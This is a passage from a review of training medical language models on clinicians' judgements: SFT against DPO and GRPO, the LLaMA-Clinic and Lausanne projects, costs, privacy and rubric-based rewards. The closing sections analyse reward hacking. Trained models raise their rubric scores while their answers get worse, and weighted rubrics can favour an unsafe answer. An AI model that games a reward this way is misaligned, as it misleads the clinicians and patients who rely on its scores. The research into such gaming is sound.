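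SFT probably failed here because the model had written the preferred summaries itself, so SFT mostly trained it to do what it already did. Most of the useful information was in the difference between the preferred and rejected summaries. If a specialist's reference answer contains facts the model lacks, the model can learn more from it through SFT, and DPO's advantage may be smaller.

Which method does better also depends on the amount of data. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, did more than 1,000 training runs on general tasks such as summarization and school mathematics. They fixed the total number of annotated examples and varied the share used for SFT and for DPO. SFT alone did best with fewer than 1,000 examples, while larger budgets favored a combination, often one that gave most of the examples to DPO. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples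 with a quarter used for SFT worked as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

Preference training without SFT worked badly. In mathematics, the base model often gave only an answer, and DPO did not teach it to show its reasoning in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised performance on analytical tests by 15–20%. These results are based on the assumption that a written answer costs as much as a preference, which is unlikely when a specialist supplies them.

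### The infertility study

Liu and colleagues compared SFT, DPO, GRPO and prompting on 8,201 records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The models had to explain their reasoning and predict the type of infertility, the diagnosis, the method of assisted reproduction, the drug regimen to stimulate the ovaries, and the starting dose of the stimulating hormone. DPO and GRPO started from the SFT model. Prompting meant giving the SFT model treatment guidelines to use when its predictions were uncertain. The table shows results on 821 unseen cases, including those for two DPO models trained for longer.

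| Model | Infertility type | Method of reproduction | Drug regimen | Diagnosis at least partly right | Mean dose error (international units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.6% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 87.5% | 43.9 |
| SFT with guidelines in the prompt | 90.8% | 74.8% | 59.4% | 87.2% | 48.4 |
| GRPO | 92.6% | 76.5% | 62.4% | 89.4% | 44.9 |
| DPO, one pass | 92.2% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 41.3% | 45.1 |
| DPO, two passes | 72.0% | 12.0% | 38.0% | not reported | 55.5 |
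| DPO, up to ten passes | 53.6% | 9.4% | 18.0% | not reported | 58.5 |

GRPO had the highest average accuracy on infertility type, method and regimen, at 77.1%, but this was only 0.4 points above SFT's 76.7%. Its 2.7-point lead in choosing the method was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = .118). SFT did better on the drug regimen and the dose, even though the abstract cites GRPO's figures for both as examples of strong performance.

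One pass of DPO roughly halved the share of diagnoses that were at least partly right, while the other fields changed little. Performance collapsed with further passes. Standard IVF was the recorded method in 59% of the test cases, so a model that always answered "standard IVF" would have been right about the method far more often than the DPO model was after two passes. The longest run used early stopping based on validation loss, but this did not prevent the collapse, because DPO's loss can fall while good answers become less likely. These results come from a single learning rate and a single β. Savage and colleagues tried four learning rates and three values of β, selected a model using separate development cases, and saw no such collapse.

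The comparison also changed the training data along with the objective. DPO and GRPO trained on 1,678 samples that the team had selected from the training records, partly because the cases were rare or because the SFT model tended to get them wrong. No SFT model was trained further on those samples, so GRPO's small lead could come from the choice of cases.

Two reproductive medicine specialists, who also co-wrote the paper, then reviewed the SFT and GRPO answers to 100 cases without knowing which model had written them. They did not review the DPO answers. On a five-point scale, they rated SFT slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08) and for the feasibility of the treatment (4.21 against 4.09), but neither difference was statistically significant (adjusted P = .07 and .06).

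The result was clearer when the specialists had to pick the best answer. They chose SFT's in 51.2% of cases, GRPO's in 26.2%, and the plan in the patient's chart in 22.6%. SFT's lead over GRPO was significant (adjusted P < .001), but one specialist favoured SFT in 77.5% of head-to-head comparisons and the other in only 54%. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning that accompanied the charted plan, and specialists checked it, so the 22.6% doesn't measure how well physicians explain their own decisions.

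The specialists' ratings also agreed poorly, with a weighted kappa of 0.05. They rarely gave scores outside 3 to 5, which lowers kappa, but two measures less sensitive to this narrow range still showed weak agreement, at 0.26 and 0.32. The specialists flagged unsupported content in 18.5% of SFT's answers and 15% of GRPO's. Of the 67 flags, 55 concerned harmless details and 10 content that could be unsafe.

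Liu and colleagues call the mismatch between automatic scores and specialists' ratings an "alignment paradox". A simpler explanation is that the specialists valued the written reasoning, which SFT trained on directly but GRPO's reward did not score, since it covered only four final decisions. The specialists' feasibility ratings also barely depended on the dose, with SFT's answers averaging 4.23 when the dose matched the chart exactly and 4.19 when it did not. Because the reward came from patients' records rather than specialists' choices, the result is not evidence against training on expert preferences.

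Two other studies from 2026 used reinforcement learning with automatic rewards after SFT. In *KlinikeBench*, a 4-billion-parameter model interviewed simulated patients and ordered tests. SFT on successful examples raised the share of essential questions it asked from 39.7% to 77.5%, and its diagnostic accuracy from 26% to 39%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO could improve diagnosis further, but improving the questioning proved difficult, and the gains on the 50 test cases remained uncertain. In *OpenTumorBoard*, a small model learned to reproduce the decisions of panels of cancer specialists. Its average score across four decisions rose from 1.78 to 2.11 with SFT, then to 2.23 with reinforcement learning on the same cases. SFT had already gone through those cases 50 times, so too little SFT is unlikely to explain the second gain.

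### What a decisive experiment would hold constant

A fair test would begin with one SFT model and one set of cases. The model would write two drafts for each case, and clinicians would choose the better one. The team would then train four versions from the same starting point:

| Version | Further training | Source of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Continued SFT | Imitate the preferred drafts | Clinicians' choices |
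| DPO with clinicians | Train on the preferred and rejected drafts | Clinicians' choices |
| DPO with an AI judge | Train on the same drafts, with new labels | Another AI model |
| SFT on corrections | Imitate drafts that clinicians have corrected | Clinicians' edits |

Continued SFT and DPO with clinician judges would use the same preferred drafts, so a difference between them would show the effect of the objective and the rejected drafts. The two DPO versions would differ only in who judged the drafts, so comparing them would show whether clinicians' judgments add anything beyond those of a cheaper AI judge. Comparing clinician-judged DPO with SFT on corrections would show whether clinicians' time is better spent judging drafts or correcting them.

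For that last comparison, the team should give each method the same hours of clinical work, not the same number of examples. Clinicians on the evaluation site MedArena took a median of 55 seconds to choose between two answers. At that speed, they would make about 6,500 choices in 100 hours. If correcting a draft took ten minutes, they would make 600 corrections in the same time. A team that gave each method 600 examples would be comparing about nine hours of choosing with 100 hours of correcting.

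The comparison should also account for computing time, because a step of DPO takes more computation than a step of SFT. If both methods make the same number of passes over the data, DPO gets more computing time, but equalizing computing time gives SFT more passes. The team could run the comparison both ways. Each method should also have the same number of attempts at finding good settings, the same rule for choosing the final model, and several runs with different random seeds. Otherwise, one method could win because it was tuned more carefully.

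The clinicians who judge the results should not be the ones who supplied the training choices. Otherwise, a model may score well by learning a few people's tastes. The judges should see answers of similar length, without knowing which method produced them, and record dangerous errors separately from their overall preference. A study would need about 780 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 55–45 preference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 cases, the true split would have to be about 64–36 to give the same chance of detection.

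## What happened when open models were trained on clinicians' own judgements?

Two projects that trained open models on clinicians' own judgements report good results, but neither has shown how much of the improvement came from those judgements. One produced a model for Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV), and the other produced LLaMA-Clinic, which writes notes from doctor-patient conversations. The label "preference-aligned" also covers models that learned the preferences of other AI models, so it doesn't show that a model was trained on clinicians' judgements.

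### Whose preferences did "preference-aligned" models learn?

The Abu Dhabi company M42 used AI feedback to train Med42-v2, which it released in 2024. In *Med42-v2*, Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024) describe the stage after SFT as aligning the model with human preferences, but they found human feedback too hard to collect at scale, so they ran DPO on two public datasets of AI preferences. In one, Mistral-7B, a small general model, wrote five answers to each prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and the worst. The prompts covered general topics, and Med42 wrote none of the answers.

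The largest Med42-v2 model averaged 81.2 on seven tests, most of them medical, against 80.5 for Meta's own version of the same base model. Christophe and colleagues give no score for the model after SFT but before DPO, so the gain could come from either stage.

*The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2026) describes Aloe Beta, a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center that were trained with DPO to make them safer and harder to trick into giving harmful answers. Clinicians probably did not choose the answers in the alignment data one by one, because the data contain 276,000 samples, and judging that many would take about 4,200 hours at the 55 seconds MedArena's users typically took per choice. Clinicians did compare the finished models. On medical exam questions, the four Aloe models scored between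 0.1 and 3.4 points higher than the general versions of their base models, but that difference reflects the combined effect of SFT, DPO and merging the weights of several models.

Fan and colleagues' 2025 study of intensive-care nursing notes was further from expert feedback than it sounds. They ranked the three versions of every note in the same order of quality, with GPT's rewrite first, Mistral's second and the nurse's original last. Three pairs for each of 7,070 notes gives the 21,210 pairs they report. They call GPT's rewrites "expert-verified" in the abstract, but write in the limitations section that no human expert validated the pairs. Both statements can be true if experts checked the rewrites but never compared them with the alternatives.

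Ranking the nurse's note last is risky, because the nurse is the only one of the three writers who saw the patient. In one example, a nurse recorded new ventilator settings: an inspiratory pressure of 22, a positive end-expiratory pressure of 7.5 and 50% oxygen. After DPO, the model wrote that the inspiratory pressure had fallen from 12 to 7.5 and the oxygen from 60% to 50%. It had invented both starting values and attached the 7.5 to the wrong setting. The accuracy scores printed beside the example are 79.6 out of 100 for the DPO model and 60.0 for the original note. A rewrite cannot be more faithful to the original note than the note itself, so the scores probably reflect polish as well as accuracy.

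Fan and colleagues also trained an SFT model for comparison, but on only 500 examples. They compared it with the DPO models only on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The best DPO version scored 14.0 and the SFT version 15.2 (lower is better). This difference is weak evidence of clinical quality, and the DPO model had far more training data.

### The Lausanne project

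At CHUV, clinicians supplied both the questions and the verdicts. They wrote vignettes, then judged models' answers on the MOOVE platform. The hospital used the results to align a 70-billion-parameter Meditron model, which it named Llama-3.1-Meditron-3-CHUV. The two public accounts of the project give different totals:

| | CHUV's web page | Carra's 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 241 clinicians | 231 experts |
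| Vignettes | More than 3,700 | 3,394 |
| Evaluations | More than 12,500 | More than 10,000 |

The talk may cover only the data the team analysed for its paper, but neither account includes an explanation for the difference. On the web page's figures, the average clinician wrote about 15 vignettes and completed about 52 evaluations. It is unclear from either account whether an evaluation is one choice between two answers or one set of scores, so the number of preference pairs is unknown.

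CHUV reports significant improvements over the base model on 11 dimensions, including safety, fairness, clarity and relevance to the context. It also reports performance comparable to that of leading proprietary systems, which it does not name. Carra adds that taking part built clinicians' trust in the model without making them less vigilant.

The training method, the test cases and the sizes of these effects are not public. Carra described the paper as under review. CHUV calls the preference dataset, MOOVE-CHUV, the largest of its kind ever released in medical AI, but there seems to be no public copy.

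Without those details, it is unclear how much the clinicians' choices improved the model. Extra training on questions from the hospital's own specialties could also have improved it, regardless of who judged the answers. If the same clinicians supplied the training choices and judged the final model, it may just have learned their preferences.

The improvements on 11 dimensions are also weaker evidence than 11 independent results would be, because a clinician who likes an answer tends to score it higher on everything. Comparing the clinician-trained model with one trained on an AI judge's choices would separate the effect of the clinicians' judgements from the effect of extra training.

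### LLaMA-Clinic

LLaMA-Clinic is much better documented. Wang and colleagues, who first posted their work in 2024, trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to turn a conversation into two parts of a clinic note. The "Subjective" part records what the patient reports, and the "Assessment and Plan" part gives the doctor's reasoning and the next steps.

The reference notes in the public dataset varied widely in style and quality, so the team's physicians first agreed on a standard format. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro then wrote new reference notes in that format. Training had four stages:

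1. **Continued pretraining** on hospital discharge summaries.
2. **SFT** on Gemini's notes.
3. **DPO with AI feedback**, in three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote a new note for every conversation. That note became the rejected answer, and Gemini's note was always the preferred one. The team calls this method DistillDirect.
4. **DPO with physicians' feedback**, in two rounds, using three physicians' choices between the model's notes and their small corrections.

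DistillDirect is on-policy only for the rejected notes, because Gemini writes the preferred ones. It also relies on Gemini's note always being better, an assumption the team checked by reading notes in every round.

The gains from the AI-feedback stage depend heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with Gemini's notes, for the model that went on to the physicians' stage.

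| Part of the note | Temperature | After SFT | After DistillDirect | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Subjective | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Assessment and Plan | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Assessment and Plan | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

For the Assessment and Plan, lowering the SFT model's temperature achieved most of what three rounds of DPO achieved at the higher temperature, without further training. The remaining gain cannot all be attributed to DPO. The team used half of its conversations for SFT and the other half for DistillDirect, so the second stage also introduced reference notes that the model had not seen. More SFT on those notes might also have helped.

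The physicians' stage used 147 conversations, each of which produced two parts of a note, for a total of 294 prompts. Physicians were instructed to judge whether a note was accurate, followed the format and was ready for use. They were also instructed to ignore any medical error that came from the conversation itself, so their choices taught the model how to record a visit rather than how to treat the patient.

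The evidence that this stage helped is informal. Two of the three reviewers noticed fewer invented facts after one round of DPO. But the team generated all the first-round notes at a temperature of 0.6 and the second-round notes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and physicians tended to prefer notes written at lower temperatures. The lower temperatures could therefore explain some of the improvement. The physicians' corrections are another complication, because the preferred notes contained facts that the model had not written.

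Wang and colleagues then ran a blind test on 40 new conversations. Three physicians whose choices had not been used in training rated notes written by LLaMA-Clinic, by Gemini and by the three physicians whose choices had trained the model. On readiness for real use, LLaMA-Clinic's Assessment and Plan sections scored 4.2 out of 5 and the physician-written ones scored 4.1, according to the abstract, but the body of the paper gives 4.1 and 4.0. The team did not test whether the 0.1 difference was statistically significant.

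LLaMA-Clinic's notes were slightly less accurate than the physicians'. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters may have accepted small mistakes in notes that needed less editing. Across all three criteria, raters judged LLaMA-Clinic's notes acceptable or better in 90.4% of individual evaluations. One physician also checked the imperfect notes and found that harm was unlikely from any written by LLaMA-Clinic or the physicians, but that one of Gemini's could have caused mild to moderate harm.

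Gemini had the highest average score on all three criteria, although nobody had trained it on these physicians' choices. A capable model with a clear description of the format can evidently do this task well without preference training. LLaMA-Clinic's advantages were that a hospital could run it on its own machines and that it cost less, at an estimated $800 per million notes compared with $3,000 for Gemini.

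The blind test therefore supports the four-stage process as a whole, but it doesn't isolate what the physicians' feedback added. The team could have measured this by including notes from the model as it stood before the fourth stage, though reviewers would have had to read one more note per case. The team has published its physicians' choices, so another group could still train a version without them and run the comparison.

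### How much work a hospital would need to do

A hospital that wants to train a model on its clinicians' judgements could work through these steps:

1. Choose one task and agree on what a good answer contains, as the LLaMA-Clinic physicians did.
2. Collect realistic prompts and reserve some for testing.
3. Have the current SFT model write drafts. Ask clinicians to choose between them, correct the better one and give a short reason.
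4. Train one version with DPO and another with the same amount of extra SFT.
5. Have different clinicians compare the two versions blind.
6. Release the better version to a small group of users who check every output.

None of these projects tested how results changed with the number of clinicians' judgements used in training, so the minimum needed is unknown. LLaMA-Clinic used 294 prompts for a narrow task with a fixed format, while CHUV collected more than 12,500 evaluations across 22 specialties. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues had physicians verify 7,034 preference examples, but used the examples to write scoring criteria. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments on general tasks, SFT alone worked best when there were fewer than 1,000 training examples. A hospital that can collect only a few hundred judgements may therefore do better by having clinicians correct drafts and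 using the corrected versions for SFT.

Clinicians' time is likely to be the main constraint. For LLaMA-Clinic, labelling by physicians took longer than any other stage of development. A hypothetical time budget for a mid-sized project allows five minutes per judgement, roughly the time needed to read two long answers in full.

| Work | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between drafts | 3,000 | 250 |
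| Second opinions on a fifth of the pairs | 600 | 50 |
| Blind test against the SFT version | 780 | 65 |
| Rejudging pairs after guidelines change, per year | 300 | 25 |
| Total for the first year | 4,680 | 390 |

At the same pace, CHUV's 12,500 evaluations would have taken more than 1,000 hours, or a little over four hours per clinician. Writing the vignettes would have taken more time.

Doctors' pay varies too much between countries for one figure to be a useful guide. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, researchers paid senior doctors in Rwanda about $9.17 for each answer they evaluated. At that rate, 12,500 evaluations would cost about $115,000, and hiring specialists in Switzerland would cost much more. Volunteers cost less, but they still have to give up clinical time or their evenings.

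Computing needs depend mostly on model size. Fan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with DPO in one to two hours on a single data-centre GPU. Wang and colleagues also used one GPU for DPO on their 13-billion-parameter model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, in this case less than 1% of the total. For the 70-billion-parameter Med42-v2, Christophe and colleagues used 32 GPUs of a newer type.

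Many hospitals don't have that much computing power. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), a separate study at CHUV, used a server with three GPUs and 72 GB of GPU memory in total. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 GB just to hold its weights at the usual precision. The researchers left out models of that size, and they did no fine-tuning because most hospitals lack the computing power for it. A hospital in that position would need a university partner or rented machines that meet its privacy rules.

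Failed training runs also add to the cost. When Wang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate, the overlap score of one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.51 to 0.10 between two rounds of DPO. Their cost estimates exclude failed experiments like this one. A hospital without an experienced machine-learning engineer could easily spend more on failed runs than on the successful one.

### Keeping patients' information out of the model

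The safest prompts are vignettes that clinicians invent, because they need not describe any real patient. Judgements of real drafts are more useful for a task such as writing discharge summaries, but each pair then contains part of a patient's record. A clinician's correction can add details that were not in the draft. A model trained on these pairs can memorize patient details and repeat them later. The risk is greatest if the hospital releases the model or the dataset, since outsiders can then search either one for as long as they like.

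Removing names and dates helps protect patients' privacy, but how well this works depends on the tool. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, the best general models of up to 24 billion parameters reached F1 scores of only 0.33 to 0.34 for finding identifying details in French clinical documents. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.94. Even with a score of 0.94, some details would get through, and a rare disease or an unusual accident can identify a patient without a name.

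Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. In its simplest form, for any possible set of trained models M:

P(training on data with the record gives a model in M) ≤ e^ε × P(training on data without it gives a model in M)

The same limit applies with the two datasets swapped. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the model about whether a record was in the training data. With ε = 1, including the record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 8, the limit rises to almost 3,000 times. Developers usually enforce the limit by capping each example's influence on an update and adding random noise.

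*PrivMedChat* (March 2026) applies differential privacy to every stage of RLHF for medical dialogue. This matters because SFT, the reward model and reinforcement learning can each expose patients' data. If only reinforcement learning is protected, the model may already have memorized a patient's record during SFT.

Hospitals would still have a problem with the noise, which does more damage when the dataset is small. A few thousand judgements from clinicians is a small dataset for this method. The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient appears in 20 preference pairs, protecting each pair separately gives that patient much less protection than the stated ε suggests. Clinicians need some protection too, because a dataset that links their names to their judgements would show who preferred a dangerous answer.

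### Keeping the feedback current

A preference pair can become harmful when a guideline changes. If clinicians preferred an answer because it recommended the standard drug at the time, DPO will keep training the model to prefer that answer after the drug falls out of favour. The pair does not show that it is out of date, so the hospital should store the date, the clinician's reason and the relevant guideline with each judgement. Staff can then find the affected pairs and judge them again. The hospital should then retrain from the SFT model, because further training on top of the old preferences may not remove them completely.

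Facts that change often are better kept in documents that the software adds to the prompt, where staff can replace them in minutes. This only partly solves the problem, because models may not apply a new guideline in full. Preferences about when to ask for missing information or refer a patient should stay valid longer.

The base model also goes out of date, often sooner than the guidelines. In *Wie die EPFL offene KI-Modelle für die Medizin entwickelt* (2026), an interview in the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche, Hartley says new open models appear almost every week. Fine-tuning that depends on one base model may be obsolete by the time it is released, so her laboratory built MeditronFO as a process it can repeat on new base models.

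The laboratory's own results suggest that an older model can quickly fall behind. EPFLiGHT's *Apertus-70B-MeditronFO*, the public description of one MeditronFO model, reports that automatic judges preferred that model to Llama-3.1-70B-Meditron in 96.6% of comparisons. The newer model had SFT but no preference training. The older one appears to be the kind of model CHUV started from, without the hospital's alignment. The comparison doesn't show how the CHUV version would have done, and automatic judges may favour longer answers. Still, a hospital should check whether a newer base model would help more than another round of feedback.

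Some of the clinicians' work can be reused if the hospital changes the base model. The vignettes remain useful as prompts and test cases. The old preference pairs are off-policy for the new model, so clinicians will probably also need to judge some of its drafts.

Those judgements may be harder to collect a second time. At a Belgian hospital that built a chatbot into its electronic health record, voluntary feedback fell after the pilot. The clinicians who keep responding may also be unrepresentative, for example because they comment only when an answer annoys them. A hospital that depends on regular feedback should set aside paid time for it and choose the drafts for review at random, so that the training data also include ordinary answers that clinicians wouldn't otherwise report.

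## Can clinicians' standards be written down and applied by a machine?

Clinicians can write down much of what they look for in an answer, and a language model can check those criteria at a small fraction of the cost of having clinicians do it. Training on written criteria has greatly raised models' scores on medical tests, but a model may learn to score points without giving better answers. In one experiment, a model's score rose on the kind of criteria used in training but fell by half on physicians' criteria that the training had left out.

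### Why reinforcement learning needs an automatic score

GRPO needs a score for every answer the model writes during training. In the runs that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts at each of 300 steps, or 153,600 answers per run. MedArena's users typically took 55 seconds to make a judgement, and at that rate a clinician would need about 2,350 hours to score them all. A second run would produce new answers, which would also need scoring.

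Developers therefore ask clinicians for criteria instead of asking them to judge individual answers. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer, and a language model, called an LLM judge, replaces the person who would check each new answer against the list. Clinicians may shape the criteria, but the model decides whether an answer meets them.

Dou and colleagues' 2024 scores for diagnostic reasoning were an early version of this, but the team used them only to build preference pairs for DPO. Newer projects use such scores directly as rewards and write separate criteria for each question.

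### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not. The usual reward is:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria that apply to the answer) / (sum of the positive weights)

A negative result counts as 0. Suppose a man with back pain asks what he can take for it and adds that he hasn't been able to urinate since the morning. This is a red flag, because something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine, and he needs to go to hospital the same day. Answer A is short, tells him to go to hospital now and explains why. Answer B is long and helpful about painkillers, but suggests a clinic appointment next week.

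| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to take painkillers safely | +4 | No | Yes |
| Asks about numbness or weakness in the legs | +3 | No | Yes |
| Explains what could be causing the pain | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Misses the red flag and doesn't send him to hospital that day | −6 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 3/10 = 0.3 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

GRPO would favour B, although B could leave the man with permanent nerve damage. A version of the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also awards points for avoiding a penalty. This raises the rewards to 0.56 for A and 0.63 for B, so B still scores higher. Any penalty above 7 would put A ahead, so whoever sets the weights has to foresee how many points an unsafe answer could earn on less important criteria.

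### HealthBench as a test and as a pattern for training

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 applies the criteria, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. A subset called HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

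OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as having 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help. Doctors tried to make the models fail in about a third of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0.

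These tests were still in use in mid-2026. In June, LLM Reference's *HealthBench*, a leaderboard page covering three models, listed a top score of 57.0, adjusted for answer length. LLM Reference also listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.1 on the Hard cases and, by July, at 60.5 on HealthBench Professional.

HealthBench has also been used to train models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained them on 4,000 of its conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. The test conversations were new to the models, but the criteria for grading them came from the same project and followed the same format as those used in training. A model can score higher by learning what HealthBench tends to reward, such as mentioning more precautions, without becoming more useful to a doctor with other priorities.

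### ClinAlign: from 7,034 rubrics to 119 principles

ClinAlign, from February 2026, involves physicians more deeply than most rubric projects. Lyu and colleagues built its training data in six steps:

1. They collected 103,575 questions from public datasets in which people had compared chatbots' answers. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical ones.
2. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, and the majority decided. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.47. Individual physicians agreed with the original users only 60–64% of the time.
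3. GPT-5.1 read the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, then drafted 7 to 20 criteria.
4. One physician flagged criteria that were wrong, vague or missing, and another checked the changes. About three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three.
5. The team sorted the criteria by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. It grouped similar ones and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles. One principle, for cases where an emergency is possible but not certain, calls for calm language and a clear order of next steps.
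6. For 16,872 new questions, GPT-5.1 looked up the relevant principles, about 23 per question, and turned them into criteria. Physicians did not write these rubrics.

The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or a little over five minutes and about $2 per example. If those hours include the choices in step 2, physicians averaged only about a minute each time they looked at an example.

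Lyu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO, using the larger Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table shows scores on HealthBench and on two parts of LLMEval-Med, a Chinese-built medical test.

| Training rubrics | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench, all | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
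| Corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Generated from principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Generated from principles, with the new questions added | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On the Hard cases, the physicians' corrections added only 1.7 points to the 16.0 that came from the drafts. They added more on the full test and on reasoning, but the safety score fell by 3.6 points. Lyu and colleagues write that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but this safety score does not support that claim.

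GPT-5.1 had already seen which answer the physicians preferred when it wrote the drafts, so the small gain from corrections doesn't mean that physicians contributed little. To measure the value of their choices, the team would need another set of drafts based on the original users' preferences, or on no preferences at all.

The principles are the more useful result for a hospital whose clinicians have little time. Rubrics generated from them did about as well as rubrics corrected individually, and covering more questions helped further. In a separate test with a fixed amount of computing, training on many different questions worked better than repeating a few. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) also reports that reusable criteria performed competitively with criteria people had written for each case, and cost much less. ClinAlign's full method raised the score of a larger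 model, Qwen3-30B, from 15.0 to 33.4 on the Hard cases. However, these are all automatic scores, and in ClinAlign's main results, clinicians did not compare answers from before and after training.

### ProMedical's safety veto

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, tackle the problem in the back-pain case, where an answer makes up for a dangerous omission with smaller points. Their rubrics separate basic clinical quality, bonuses for qualities such as empathy, and safety violations:

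reward = (quality + small bonus, up to a maximum) − λ × (number of safety violations)

They set the penalty λ to at least the maximum score, so a single violation cancels any points an answer could get. If missing the red flag counted as a violation, answer B would score below zero and answer A would still score 0.3.

Experts in this project defined the instructions for writing rubrics. Gemini 3 Pro used them to write rubrics for about 50,000 questions, while medical professionals corrected batches of 500 that became examples for the next batch. GPT-4.1 then applied the criteria and matched experts' verdicts 93.2% of the time. Licensed physicians checked every answer in a test set of 795 cases.

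A veto works only if the judge detects the violation. The reward model that Geng and colleagues trained on this data detected 86.8% of violations in the test set, so the veto would have missed about one in eight. GPT-5 detected only 73.9%.

Geng and colleagues report in their abstract that training Qwen3-8B improved accuracy by 22.3% and safety by 21.7%. Those figures match the reward model's improvement at judging other models' answers, not an improvement in writing answers. The researchers also trained a model to write answers, and it beat versions trained with other reward signals on both HealthBench and their own test.

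### InfiMed-ORBIT and the cost of copying a benchmark

In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, first released in October 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the criteria instead of asking clinicians for new ones. For each of about 2,000 online consultations, their software found similar HealthBench cases and criteria, which the model used as examples to write roughly 12 criteria for the new case. Clinicians contributed mainly through the HealthBench rubrics they had already written for OpenAI. A physician also reviewed criteria for 60 cases and rated 90.7% of them clinically meaningful.

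The method raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench Hard from 7.0 to 27.5 with 2,000 consultations, and to 37.3 with 28,000. In the larger run, completeness rose from 0.8 to 48.9 and accuracy from 24.1 to 38.1, but communication quality fell from 57.5 to 42.1.

A score of 37.3 puts this 4-billion-parameter model above GPT-5.6 Sol, which LLM Reference lists at 31.1 before the adjustment for length. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but few doctors would conclude that the small model gives better advice. The small model has probably learned much about what HealthBench rewards. Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the Hard cases out of the examples, so the model couldn't memorize the test, but it could still learn the test's style.

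One of their experiments shows how much the examples matter. Rubrics written with HealthBench examples led to a score of 17.9, while rubrics that a single model wrote without them led to 10.7. The original model scored 7.2 with the same judge. Some of that difference may come from the physicians' expertise reflected in the examples, and some from practice at the kind of test later used to score the model.

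### When the score rises and the answers get worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this risk by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, then scoring it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set was specific to each case, like the training rubrics. The other contained criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

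After training, the case-specific score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the physicians' agreed criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model applied both sets of criteria. Two judges that compared the answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

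Cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the agreed criteria unchanged, so length alone did not cause the fall. The weighted sum was a large part of the problem. When the researchers edited the original model's answers before any training, naming one more medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

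Their remedy is to group related criteria so that an answer earns points from a group only if it meets every criterion in it. In the back-pain case, advice about painkillers would then count only if the answer also told the man to go to hospital. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Adding to each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care, brought the score on the agreed criteria to 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model's score, although that model's cautious answers left out more of what the case-specific criteria required.

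*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case, also does more than add up points, giving no credit to answers that score below a threshold set with physicians' help. However, an answer could pass such a threshold and still miss the most important criterion.

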